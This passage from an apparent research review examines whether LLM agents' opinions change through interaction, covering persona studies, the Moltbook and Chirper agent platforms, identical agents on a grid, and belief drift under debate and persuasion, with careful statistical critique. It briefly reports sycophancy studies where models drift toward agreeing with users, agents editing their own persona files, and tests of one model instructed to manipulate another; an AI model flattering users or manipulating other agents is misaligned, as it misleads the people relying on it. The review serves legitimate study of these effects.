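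The bigger limitation is that each result for each model comes from one file of final answers, and therefore from a single run. As in the handbag market, the agents in a run count as one observation, so we can't tell how much another run would differ. Gemini's highest and lowest figures differ by the equivalent of about two agents moving one point each, which is far too little to show which kind of persuasion worked best on Gemini. The gap between Gemini and Llama is large and consistent across conditions, so it probably isn't chance. Its cause is still uncertain, because showing that persuasion moved the Llama agents would require comparing them with Llama agents left alone.

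### How the claim became narrower

The first version of *Beyond Preset Identities* claimed that agents have their own stances, which come from training and "override preset identities". In its most striking result, a rational argument for the environment persuaded over 90 per cent of neutral agents. The revised version claims that agents may accommodate some arguments while staying on their assigned side.

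The main reason for the change is the control, in which agents had no contact with each other. Neutral agents still drifted an average of 0.69 points toward the environmental side, about what would happen if seven in ten moved one point by themselves. Nine in ten neutral agents moving to that side is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. The first version had no condition that could reveal this drift.

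The paper also does not clearly show that the bias is innate. GPT-4o's score for "innate value bias" was 0.2 or 0.3 when the researcher argued for the plant and 1.5 or 1.6 when the researcher argued against it. A score that changes this much with the speaker's message measures persuasion as well as training. The no-contact condition separates the effect of training from that of persuasion, and it supports a more modest version of the original idea. GPT-4o leans towards the environment, and this affects agents with neutral personas, but a drift of 0.69 on a seven-point scale is too small to override their assigned neutrality.

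The first version's statistics were also weaker than they looked, because its analysis of trust treated 120 ratings as independent when they came from only four runs. The ratings came from 30 agents in each of four conditions. The revised GPT-4o results are much better supported because they use ten runs per condition.

The account of a second experiment changed in a similar way. Ten agents, including an owner, staff and customers, spent 75 steps in a virtual café with a researcher who played a temporary worker. Zhang and colleagues first wrote that the agents dismantled the café's hierarchy after a customer stormed into the bar area, and that the owner, Eleanor, soon became marginal. In the revised account, they make clear that they had scripted the confrontation. Eleanor had 63 exchanges in the first phase and 63 in the last, although two other agents who had not previously spoken to each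 other became the most active pair. During this single run, the agents changed whom they talked to but kept the same roles.

### Personas as a brake

A more forceful persona might keep agents from drifting away from their assigned opinions. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, tested how much individual lines of a persona matter. They put 500 agents on a simulated platform like Twitter and based the personas on answers to a survey of American voters. A typical persona stated whom the agent had voted for, its party, and which politicians and groups it loved or hated. They then removed these political statements in stages and left the agent's general ideology, main concerns, job and hobbies unchanged.

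With full personas, agents formed almost no ties with members of the other party. Without the party label and the love and hate lists, they formed significantly more of these ties. Michailidis and Santos concluded that language models treat persona statements as instructions. A real voter who tells a survey that she dislikes the other party may still follow a colleague who belongs to it, but an agent with "You hate Donald Trump" in every prompt is rarely that flexible.

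Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) found the same pattern across four models in a fuller study, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. Agents with full personas were already more polarised than the real respondents before they interacted. All the Democratic and Republican agents described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean. Deleting the partisan lines from the public biographies that other agents could see had little effect, so the persona in each agent's own prompt mattered more.

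Michailidis and colleagues also tested whether more detailed personas made agents less partisan. They added "You love soccer" to half of the personas and "You hate soccer" to the rest, and political polarisation did not change. The amount of detail in a persona therefore seems to matter less than whether it contains explicit partisan statements. One line about soccer is a limited test, though, and a persona with a Republican husband and a Democratic best friend might behave differently.

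Both studies measured whom agents followed and what they reposted, but not whether their opinions changed. The subsidy experiment provides more direct evidence. When Claude Opus 5 agents with a mix of starting views answered the survey repeatedly with no discussion, the standard deviation of their opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14. Agents on the same model with firmly committed personas all stayed on their assigned sides, and their standard deviation ended at 0.41. Every persona was one sentence long, so length doesn't explain the difference, but the two groups' different starting positions may explain part of it.

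Discussion then reduced the standard deviation of the committed Claude agents' opinions to 0.18. Their firm personas had limited drift when they were alone but did little to limit the influence of other agents. GPT-4.1 agents with committed personas held their positions both alone and in discussion. How much an agent can change therefore depends on how firmly its persona states a view, but the same persona may not work equally well on every model.

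This makes it harder to compare the incinerator with the handbag market. The thrifty schoolteacher's persona includes an instruction to save money but doesn't mention handbags, so the teacher can start wanting one without contradicting an explicit instruction. An environmental advocate's persona, however, includes a position on the question the town is debating. Adding "You hate designer handbags" to some personas in the market would show whether dates can overcome an explicit instruction.

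### Is an opinion a preference?

A stance on the incinerator meets the basic definition of a preference, because the agent rates whether environmental protection or economic growth matters more. But the answer has no consequences for the agent. An agent that buys a Chanel bag has less money for food the next day, while one that answers 7 on the survey neither gives up jobs nor gets cleaner air.

The scale also records changes that would not alter a vote. An advocate at 7 and an advocate at 6 would both vote against the plant. The difference between them might matter only if the town offered compensation and the second advocate accepted a smaller payment than the first. Purchases, by contrast, can miss gradual changes, since an agent's interest in a handbag can grow for days before the agent is willing to pay the price. A one-point change on a survey therefore can't be equated with a first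 purchase without an experiment that measures both.

Opinions about policy also mix values with beliefs. If the researcher convinces a supporter that the incinerator will release toxic smoke, the supporter may move from 1 to 3 while caring about jobs and health as much as before. Stigler and Becker would call this new information, and Bowles, too, keeps beliefs separate from preferences. The subsidy survey has the same problem. One of its six statements, that subsidies mainly benefit wealthier buyers who would have bought an electric car anyway, is a factual claim that an agent could come to accept without changing its values.

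A better test would ask agents what they believe about the plant's emissions and jobs, and separately how much they care about each. It could then hold a referendum in which rejecting the plant raises every household's taxes by a stated amount. If interaction changed the tax agents would accept but not their beliefs, that would be much closer to a change in preference than a move from 7 to 6.

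## Social platforms populated by agents: much contact, little measured influence

Researchers arranged all the encounters described so far, but on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents meet without an experimenter. The site works like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts, and people are supposed only to watch. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, and that the agents' interactions were sparse, unequal and rarely mutual.

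Agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program on the owner's computer, and take their persona from a file called SOUL.md. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the program fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes by default, and the agent works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

### Three tests of whether taking part changes an agent

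Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the site's first twelve days in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They define socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour that comes from sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for those of unrelated texts. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

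For agents with at least ten posts, they split each agent's history in half, averaged the embeddings in each half, and measured the distance between the averages:

drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

Drift was modest and was smallest among the agents that posted most. Agents didn't drift in a common direction and were as likely to move away from the platform's average post as towards it.

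The next test looks for learning from votes. Li, Li and Zhou took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones:

Δtop = dist(next, top) − dist(current, top)

Δbottom = dist(next, bottom) − dist(current, bottom)

net progress = Δbottom − Δtop

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's current posts are on average 0.30 away from its three most popular ones, and its next ten are 0.24 away, so Δtop is −0.06. The distance from its three least popular posts rises from 0.28 to 0.33, so Δbottom is 0.05. Net progress is 0.05 − (−0.06) = 0.11, which is positive because the agent moved towards the posts that won votes. Because an agent's topics shift for many reasons, the researchers repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled among the ten posts.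 The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both centred on zero.

The remaining test concerns comments. When an agent commented on a post, Li, Li and Zhou compared that post with the 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

influence = average similarity after − average similarity before

Subtracting the earlier similarity makes sense because agents presumably comment on posts that already resemble their own. As a baseline, the researchers used random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. The results again centred on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

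### Why busy agents seem to change least

The result about the most active agents is weaker than it looks, because an average of a few posts is noisy. Imagine an agent that never changes but writes about various things, so that any two of its posts have a similarity of s, whether they are early or late. With k posts in each half of its history, its measured drift will be roughly

drift ≈ 1 − s / (s + (1 − s)/k)

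If s is 0.4, an agent with 10 posts (k = 5) has a measured drift of about 0.23, while one with 200 posts (k = 100) has about 0.015. Neither has changed, but the quieter agent appears to have drifted 15 times as far. Li, Li and Zhou mention that small samples may make occasional posters look more variable, yet they conclude that heavy users have more inertia. Using the same number of posts from every agent would remove the problem. Their broader finding that agents changed little isn't undermined, because noise inflates every agent's measured drift.

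### What the tests could miss

All three tests measure what agents write about and how they word it. Suppose the thrifty schoolteacher posts "I would never pay for a designer handbag" one week and "I would happily pay for a designer handbag" the next. The preference has reversed, but the embeddings would probably be close because the sentences share a topic and most of their words. None of the tests measures spending, which the staged dates affected even though most of the talk on those dates was not about shopping.

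The voting test also depends on agents getting votes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger dataset covering Moltbook's first 100 days, in which the median post had a net score of zero. If eight of an agent's ten posts score zero, the choice of the bottom three is arbitrary, and the agent has little to learn from.

A single comment is also very little contact. The average commenter in Li, Li and Zhou's data wrote about 100 comments, so the 20 posts after any one comment may also follow dozens of other comments. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments. An agent also needed 40 posts in under two weeks to fill both windows, which favours unusually prolific accounts, some of them probably spammers.

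Nobody randomised the contact between agents. An agent may comment on a topic it is already posting about that day and then move on. Its similarity to the post would then fall afterwards even if the post had some influence. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving an extra upvote to a random half of new posts and checking whether the agents that wrote those posts went on to write more like them.

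### Did the agents remember any of it?

The biggest uncertainty is whether feedback ever reached the agents' memories. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents keep none between sessions, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* likewise describes agents that respond to their persona and the current thread with no record of their own past. The answer may depend on the owner's settings. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents allowed to write to their own SOUL.md file can edit their personas, and that this has led to documented cases of personality drift.

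If an agent never stores its votes, they can't influence it through memory, so a null result doesn't show whether votes would influence an agent that did store them. Many agents may not have seen the replies they got, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of agents that started a thread never returned to it. In the dating simulation, by contrast, the program saved every conversation and retrieved parts of it before the next purchase.

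Moltbook's agents do react to text that reliably gets into their prompts. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instruction files to date six changes to the instructions. New rate limits and content filters altered behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until the site made upvoting a step in the checklist. So these agents seem to respond far more readily to their instructions than to other agents.

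### People behind the accounts

Some of the apparent agents were people or were following people's instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let anyone post as any agent.

Li tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

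These figures are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts at only one in ten wake-ups, chosen at random, would score about 0.95 with no human involvement. Moltbook was also offline for 44 hours in this period. An agent with nine 4-hour gaps between posts and one 44-hour gap has an average gap of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 12, so it scores 1.5 and counts as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the outage. Irregular accounts came back first after the outage, when owners had to log their agents in again, which gives the method some support.

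Human steering could distort the socialisation tests in either direction. Telling an agent to imitate popular posts makes it look influenced, while repeatedly sending it back to the same subject hides influence that might otherwise have shown up.

### Later findings from Moltbook

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers compared the posts of 9,214 agents with the agents' written personas, before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71 per cent of the agents matched their personas less well, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities.

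But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway. In a separate analysis of posts and comments together, Feng and colleagues found that agents' average similarity to their personas fell from 0.509 on their first day to 0.476 by their seventh. Splitting an agent's history at almost any post might therefore show a decline, which could be checked by splitting it at a random post instead. A token-trading craze could also have caused the decline. On 9 February, near-identical posts for a scheme called mbc-20 made up 96 per cent of everything on the site. An agent that joined in would have strayed from its persona whatever votes it had received. Li, Li and Zhou's data stop the day before, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree.

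*Attraction, Not Adaptation* followed 42 submolts until May and found something like local cultures. In 31 of them, posts grew more alike relative to the platform-wide trend, which was toward more diversity. The submolts' vocabularies also became more distinct from one another. Yet agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike. The researchers attribute the change to newcomers that already resembled the submolt they joined, and to agents that fit in poorly and left sooner.

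A forum's posts can become more alike even if no agent changes. This would happen if a forum had three agents that post about tokens and three that post about gardening, and two of the gardeners left and two token enthusiasts joined. The evidence on newcomers is less clear, because the study judges them by their first post, and agents following Moltbook's checklist look at the feed before they write. An agent that imitated what it had just read would count as a good fit on arrival.

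Some words did spread. Early on, agents on Moltbook founded a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, and "crustafarian" became a group marker that was easy to adopt. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, counted more than 521 agents using the word in over 80 submolts. That is wide use for an invented word, but only about 0.3 per cent of the 170,000 agents they report on the platform. The word may not have started with an agent, since Ning Li could not trace any of six viral phenomena on the site to a clearly autonomous account.

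Lin and colleagues also tested whether the meanings of words become stable with use, as they tend to in human communities. From one week to the next, the typical context of a word shifted about twice as much on Moltbook as on Reddit (0.226 against 0.120). The correlation between one week's shift and the next week's was between 0.17 and 0.19 for the agent platforms and 0.313 for established Reddit forums. They interpret the lower correlation on the agent platforms as a sign that agent communities have little collective memory.

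This difference could be because Moltbook is new. A new Reddit forum scored only 0.082 in its first eight weeks, lower than Moltbook's score. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the new forum's correlation was statistically significant while Moltbook's was not, but this reflects how precisely they could measure each correlation.

### Chirper and the trouble with similar friends

The main evidence for influence comes from Chirper.ai, an older platform that resembles X. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 agents made there between April 2023 and May 2024. These agents choose whom to follow, have a memory of their past posts and actions, and usually have a persona, which the platform calls a backstory.

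Agents in the same cluster of the network were 1.22 times as similar as random pairs. The longer two agents had been connected, the more similar their posts were, with a sixfold rise over a year. Agents' posts also grew less similar to their backstories. Hashemi and Macy see both homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect, and social influence in these results.

Two connected agents can be alike because one influenced the other, because they were already alike when they connected, or because something else changed them both, such as an update to the underlying model. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described a closely related difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. When a person's behaviour moves with their group's average, the group may be influencing the person, but the person's behaviour also affects the average. Manski compared this to watching someone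 and their mirror image move together without knowing which causes the other to move. On Chirper about 43 per cent of follow links are mutual, so many agents belong to the group that may be influencing them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* cites a later proof by Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas that influence and the choice of similar partners are generally impossible to separate in observational data.

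Hashemi and Macy tried to separate selection from influence in two ways. First, they measured similarity at the time of following and found that agents were already more similar to the accounts they followed than to those they didn't, by an average ratio of 1.91. They then tracked how similarity changed with the length of the connection, and repeated this for 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Similarity rose in that group too, so matching backstories can't be the whole explanation.

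The study lacks a comparison with agents that never connected. If connected pairs went from 0.10 to 0.60 (invented numbers) while unconnected pairs went from 0.05 to 0.55, a platform-wide change could account for the whole rise. Such a change is plausible because the platform changed its underlying models around July 2023. Hashemi and Macy also found that a detector could identify the posts as machine-written more and more easily over the year, as if the agents were converging on a common style. They describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

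Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, deal with this better. They had a language model score each Chirper agent's weekly posts from 0 for the most masculine wording to 100 for the most feminine, and then fitted the equation

change in score = φ · own score last week + γ · followees' average last week + agent effect + week effect + error

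The agent effect accounts for lasting differences between agents, and the week effect accounts for anything that shifts all agents at once, such as a new model. A positive γ means that agents moved towards the accounts they followed. Because similar agents tend to follow each other, the researchers also estimated γ with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in followed accounts that a separate, supposedly unrelated factor predicts.

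Agents tended to follow others with similar scores before they showed clear signs of influencing each other. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score cut the odds of a new follow by 17.5 per cent, while influence was close to zero. Influence became clearly positive only in weeks 33 to 48, months after the change of models. This is the best evidence from either platform that contact changes agents, but it is limited. Only two of the seven periods showed a significant effect. Chirper also ran its agents on several models at once, so a change that affected only some of them could still move connected agents together, and the week effect would not remove it. Gendered wording, like the topic of a post, is also not a direct measure of preference.

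The most obvious difference between the platforms is memory, which would explain why influence appears on Chirper and not on Moltbook. Study length may matter as much. The longest Moltbook study covered 100 days, and a Chirper study of that length would have missed the period in which Fadaei and colleagues found influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a random half of new Moltbook agents a lasting memory and follow both halves for a year.

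## Agents given no persona: blank agents and ordinary assistants

Most of the agents described so far had a persona, so an agent that developed a new preference may have been following a hint in that persona. Researchers have ruled this out by testing agents without personas, using both blank agents on a grid and ordinary assistants such as GPT-5.

### Ten identical agents on an empty grid

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents at random on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and started with no personality, goal or memories. Only their names and coordinates differed. In each of 100 steps, an agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote the short summary that served as its memory, and then moved one square or stayed put.

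After the first step, one agent's memory included a note that it had no specific goal. By step 100, its memory described an alliance of ten agents searching for hidden treasure. The grid contained no treasure. The agent had invented it in a message at step 10, and the idea spread to nearby agents. This looks like a new shared goal that came from conversation, although treasure hunts are also a common plot in the stories that models learn from.

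Takata and colleagues varied the range of agents' messages from 0 to 25 squares and ran each version ten times. At every range, the agents mostly moved up and to the right, which looks like a quirk of the model and gives little sign that they wanted treasure. But they rarely stayed put when no message could reach them and often did when messages could, so contact changed at least one kind of choice.

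### Could chance and position explain their personalities?

To measure personality, Takata and colleagues gave each agent the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator before and after the 100 steps. This test uses 93 either-or questions to sort people into 16 four-letter types: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. At the end, four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the other three were ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. The researchers concluded that individuality had emerged through interaction.

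Much of the change was common to the group, though. Eight of the nine agents that started as feeling types ended as thinking types, and all ten remained judging types. Chance could also account for the variety that was left. The agents' initial scores on the first three letters were close to 50 per cent, so a few different answers could change a letter. If coin tosses had decided those three letters, the expected number of types among ten agents would be

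8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

The agents showed five.

This randomness more likely came from the agents' writing than from the test, because eight of the agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions at the start. Random sampling soon gives identical agents different memories, even if they never meet. The version with no messages is a good control for this. It produced fewer personality types than the versions with messages, which suggests that contact added some variety, but Takata and colleagues don't test whether the difference is larger than chance. ENTJ was the most common type in every version, including the one without messages, so agents that presumably started as INFJ changed type without hearing from anyone.

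An agent's position may also matter, because its coordinates appear in its prompt and determine whom it meets. Takata and colleagues suggest that one agent's name or position may explain why it was an INTJ before anything had happened. Giving all ten agents the same name and coordinates for the final test would remove the direct effect of these details on their answers, but leave the effect of the agents they had met. Researchers should also reverse the order of the answers, since *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that this alone often changes what models choose.

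*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes Takata and colleagues' work as observational and says that it leaves the mechanism implicit. This is a little unfair, because Takata and colleagues did vary the range of messages. However, they never moved a memory from one agent to another to see what would transfer with it.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a test, using agents that do have personas. In 20 pairs of agents, the researchers gave one agent either the persona or the memory of the other. Each transplant moved the recipient's behaviour about 60 per cent of the way towards the donor's, with memory moving it slightly further than persona. The two effects add up to about 120 per cent, rather than the 100 per cent expected if they worked separately, probably because the donor's persona influenced what the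 donor wrote in its memory. This experiment is close to the proposed test of copying the thrifty schoolteacher's dates into a mechanic's file, and it suggests that the mechanic would behave a good deal like the teacher.

### Asking, talking and asking again

Ordinary assistants have no written persona, but their developers have trained them to behave in a certain way. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much their views change with a before-and-after test. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, and then asked the same question again with all the text from the activity still in its prompt. If x is the question, y the answer and c the accumulated text, the comparison is between

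p(y | x, no context) and p(y | x, c)

In the debates, two models argued opposite sides. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other. Both conditions used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that a model might refuse as unsafe. One dilemma asked whether a city should let street artists perform without a permit for loudspeakers. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words by a conservative or progressive author, such as Roger Scruton or Karl Marx, and then answered 51 questions about policies such as gun control. In the research condition, it searched the web for material about the same works.

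Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by asking models what they would do in a situation, or by giving them software tools and recording which ones they used. They used another model to classify which side each action favoured. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of behaviours that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
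| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

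The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts and research. Appeals to values, social norms, empathy or respected figures changed 61 to 66 per cent of GPT-5's views and 15 to 29 per cent of Claude's.

Geng and colleagues varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds. The agents' stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, but their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An agent's answers after two rounds may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act after ten.

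GPT-5's large figures may not reflect a change in its values. Half of the debate and persuasion questions concerned whether to comply with a possibly harmful request. Claude often refused such requests, and Geng and colleagues think its refusals made it more likely to convince the other assistant that a request was harmful. GPT-5 could accept that a request was harmful and still care about safety as much as before.

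New information is a less convincing explanation for the reading results. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in each text most relevant to a policy question, but this did not consistently reduce the change in views. In a smaller test with ten questions, Grok 4 still changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading conservative works with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than its specific facts. Grok may also have been continuing in the author's voice, which would make its new answers closer to imitation than to conviction.

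The results also depend on the format of the question. After reading progressive works, Grok 4 changed between 14 and 28 per cent of its either-or answers, depending on the work. Its 0-to-100 ratings barely moved on average after those works, but they moved by 54 points after Scruton's *Conservatism*.

Some of the behavioural tests are also hard to interpret as evidence of political preferences. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and denied entry to a traveller with missing documents, which the judging model counted as support for stricter immigration controls. But a border officer who wants open borders might also turn that traveller away.

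### How many answers would have changed anyway?

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so some of these changes would have happened if Geng and colleagues had simply asked twice. They do not report a condition that does this. If a model picks one of two answers with probability q, two independent attempts will disagree with probability

2q(1 − q)

If a model choosing between two answers picks one of them 95 per cent of the time, its answers on two independent runs will differ in 9.5 per cent of cases. The figure rises to 48 per cent if it picks that answer only 60 per cent of the time.

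This concern is greater because Geng and colleagues picked debate questions on which models had given opposite answers. In some cases, one model may have happened to give an answer it rarely gives. If asked again, it would probably return to its usual answer, which would look like a change of mind.

Other studies indicate how large the noise is. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, asked eight models 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, truth and morality, and repeated the survey ten times. On average, a model's answers differed between two attempts 13 per cent of the time, from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The options appeared in a new order each time, so these figures include any effect of order. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5's judgements of persuasive arguments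 agreed between runs at least 92.8 per cent of the time, while agreement for MiniMax-M2.5 was as low as 71 per cent.

Consistency also varies a lot among models from the same period. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports ten repeated answers for each of 340 simulated survey respondents. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 or higher on both questions, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

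Noise of this size can't explain most of GPT-5's change under persuasion. Two independent attempts can disagree at most half the time, and GPT-5 changed 72.7 per cent of its answers. Noise could account for more than 50 per cent only if unusual answers had been selected. The share of views that changed was also 18 percentage points higher under persuasion than under debate, although noise should affect both equally.

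GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent of its answers to the political questions after research, so asking it those questions again must cause very little change by itself. Most of its 13.5 per cent change after reading is therefore probably a real effect of the reading.

The behaviour figures are less convincing. Grok 4 changed 23.3 per cent of its behaviours after reading and 24.7 per cent after research, although reading changed its stated views far more than research did. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini were also nearly the same in both conditions. Perhaps the models would have chosen different tools on a second attempt anyway, or the judging model was inconsistent. But such noise should be about the same after two rounds of persuasion as after ten, so it can't easily explain why behaviour kept changing with more rounds.

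Even asking twice would not be a complete control, because text can sway a model without anyone trying to persuade it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that a wrong answer in the prompt swayed models in 91.6 per cent of cases when it had no speaker attached, and in 51.3 per cent when one named speaker gave it. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a better comparison, which replays the same conversation with only the other speaker's objection removed. A placebo conversation, like the proposed evening about a power cut, would serve the same purpose in Geng and colleagues' test.

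### What newer models do

The models in Geng and colleagues' study date from 2025, and later ones may be harder to persuade. The closest repeat of the test, *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026), ran 480 debates, either between GPT-6 Luna and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or between two copies of the same model. One agent had no assigned view. The other argued for human causes of climate change, for natural causes, or for neither. Both agents rated their views before the debate and throughout its 20 rounds, on a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

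| Agent with no assigned view | Opponent | Starting rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | about 5.9 | −0.11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | about 5.9 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | about 4.7 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-6 Luna | about 4.7 | −0.93 |

GPT-6 Luna hardly changed its view, even though it accepted 98 per cent of the arguments from another copy of itself. Many of those arguments may have been easy to accept, because the opponent usually shifted towards Luna's view. Instructing the opponent to manipulate Luna had no reliable effect.

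The result is encouraging for anyone who wants stable assistants, but it covers only one question, which has a well-established scientific answer. Refusing to give up a fact is different from holding on to a preference. Testing GPT-6 Luna on Geng and colleagues' moral dilemmas, where neither answer is obviously correct, would be a fairer comparison with GPT-5.

Newer models may appear to change their minds on questions with no agreed answer because they begin by not taking a side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that only 31.5 per cent of 300 conversations kept the same verdict from the first turn to the fifth. The most common change was from neutral to agreement with the user, followed by neutral to disagreement. When questioned directly, models typically began by saying they had no personal opinions. A move away from neutrality could mean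 that the model has formed a preference, given in to pressure, or stopped withholding a leaning it already had.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues used no persuader. They let two copies of a model talk for 60 messages about anything they liked, then gave the model the worldview survey and a shorter questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, interesting and alive. Across six models, the conversations raised average scores on all four qualities. They also moved answers towards moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious, and away from mechanical explanations of the world. The researchers also tested the invitation to talk freely without a conversation, in case it caused these changes by itself, and found that it changed fewer answers than the conversations did.

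Separate conversations between copies of the same model tended to end in similar places, so these changes don't look much like individuality. Four of the seven models that held conversations drifted into spiritual or symbolic language. The copies said things that were new compared with their first answers but fairly predictable from the model. For some effects, the subject of the conversation may not matter much. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave more safe responses to harmful requests after the free conversations, and a conversation about arithmetic had an effect in the same direction.

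The two most advanced models in that study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, took the surveys but did not have the conversations, so we don't yet know how steady they would be in a long free conversation. Claude Opus 5 rarely changed its answers when asked the same question again, which would make even a small change easier to detect.

### Drift that settles at a level

If ten rounds of conversation can change half of a model's answers, a hundred rounds might seem likely to change nearly all of them. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift instead settles at a level. In one of their tasks, models rewrote a passage for eight turns in three formal bullet points, while new instructions urged them to be more conversational or add an anecdote. At each turn, the researchers compared a model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as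 a stand-in for following the original instructions. The result is a distance, D, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They describe its movement from one turn to the next as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any reminder of the original goal. Drift levels off if g is positive when D is small and negative when D is large.

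In an invented example with g(D) = 4 − 0.4D and no noise or reminders, the distance starts at 0, rises to 4, then 6.4, 7.84 and 8.7, and approaches 10, where g is zero and movement stops. If a reminder reduces the distance by 2 at every turn, the limit falls to 5. When the reminders end, the distance climbs back towards 10.

Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes they observed:

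Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

They estimate the level as the point where the line crosses zero, D = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-70B, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so the estimated level is about 14.8. They interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back when it moves too far from this level.

The slope is weak evidence for such a force. If D took a random value around a fixed average at every turn, a high value would usually precede a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. The line would then explain about half of the variation in the changes. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 49.4 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a model that reaches its usual distance almost immediately and then fluctuates at random. In one case, the fitted line has no stable level. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.444, so a turn one point too high would lead to one 1.44 points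 too low, then one 2.1 points too high, in ever larger swings. With only eight turns, this slope is more likely to be a poor estimate than a sign that the swings really grow.

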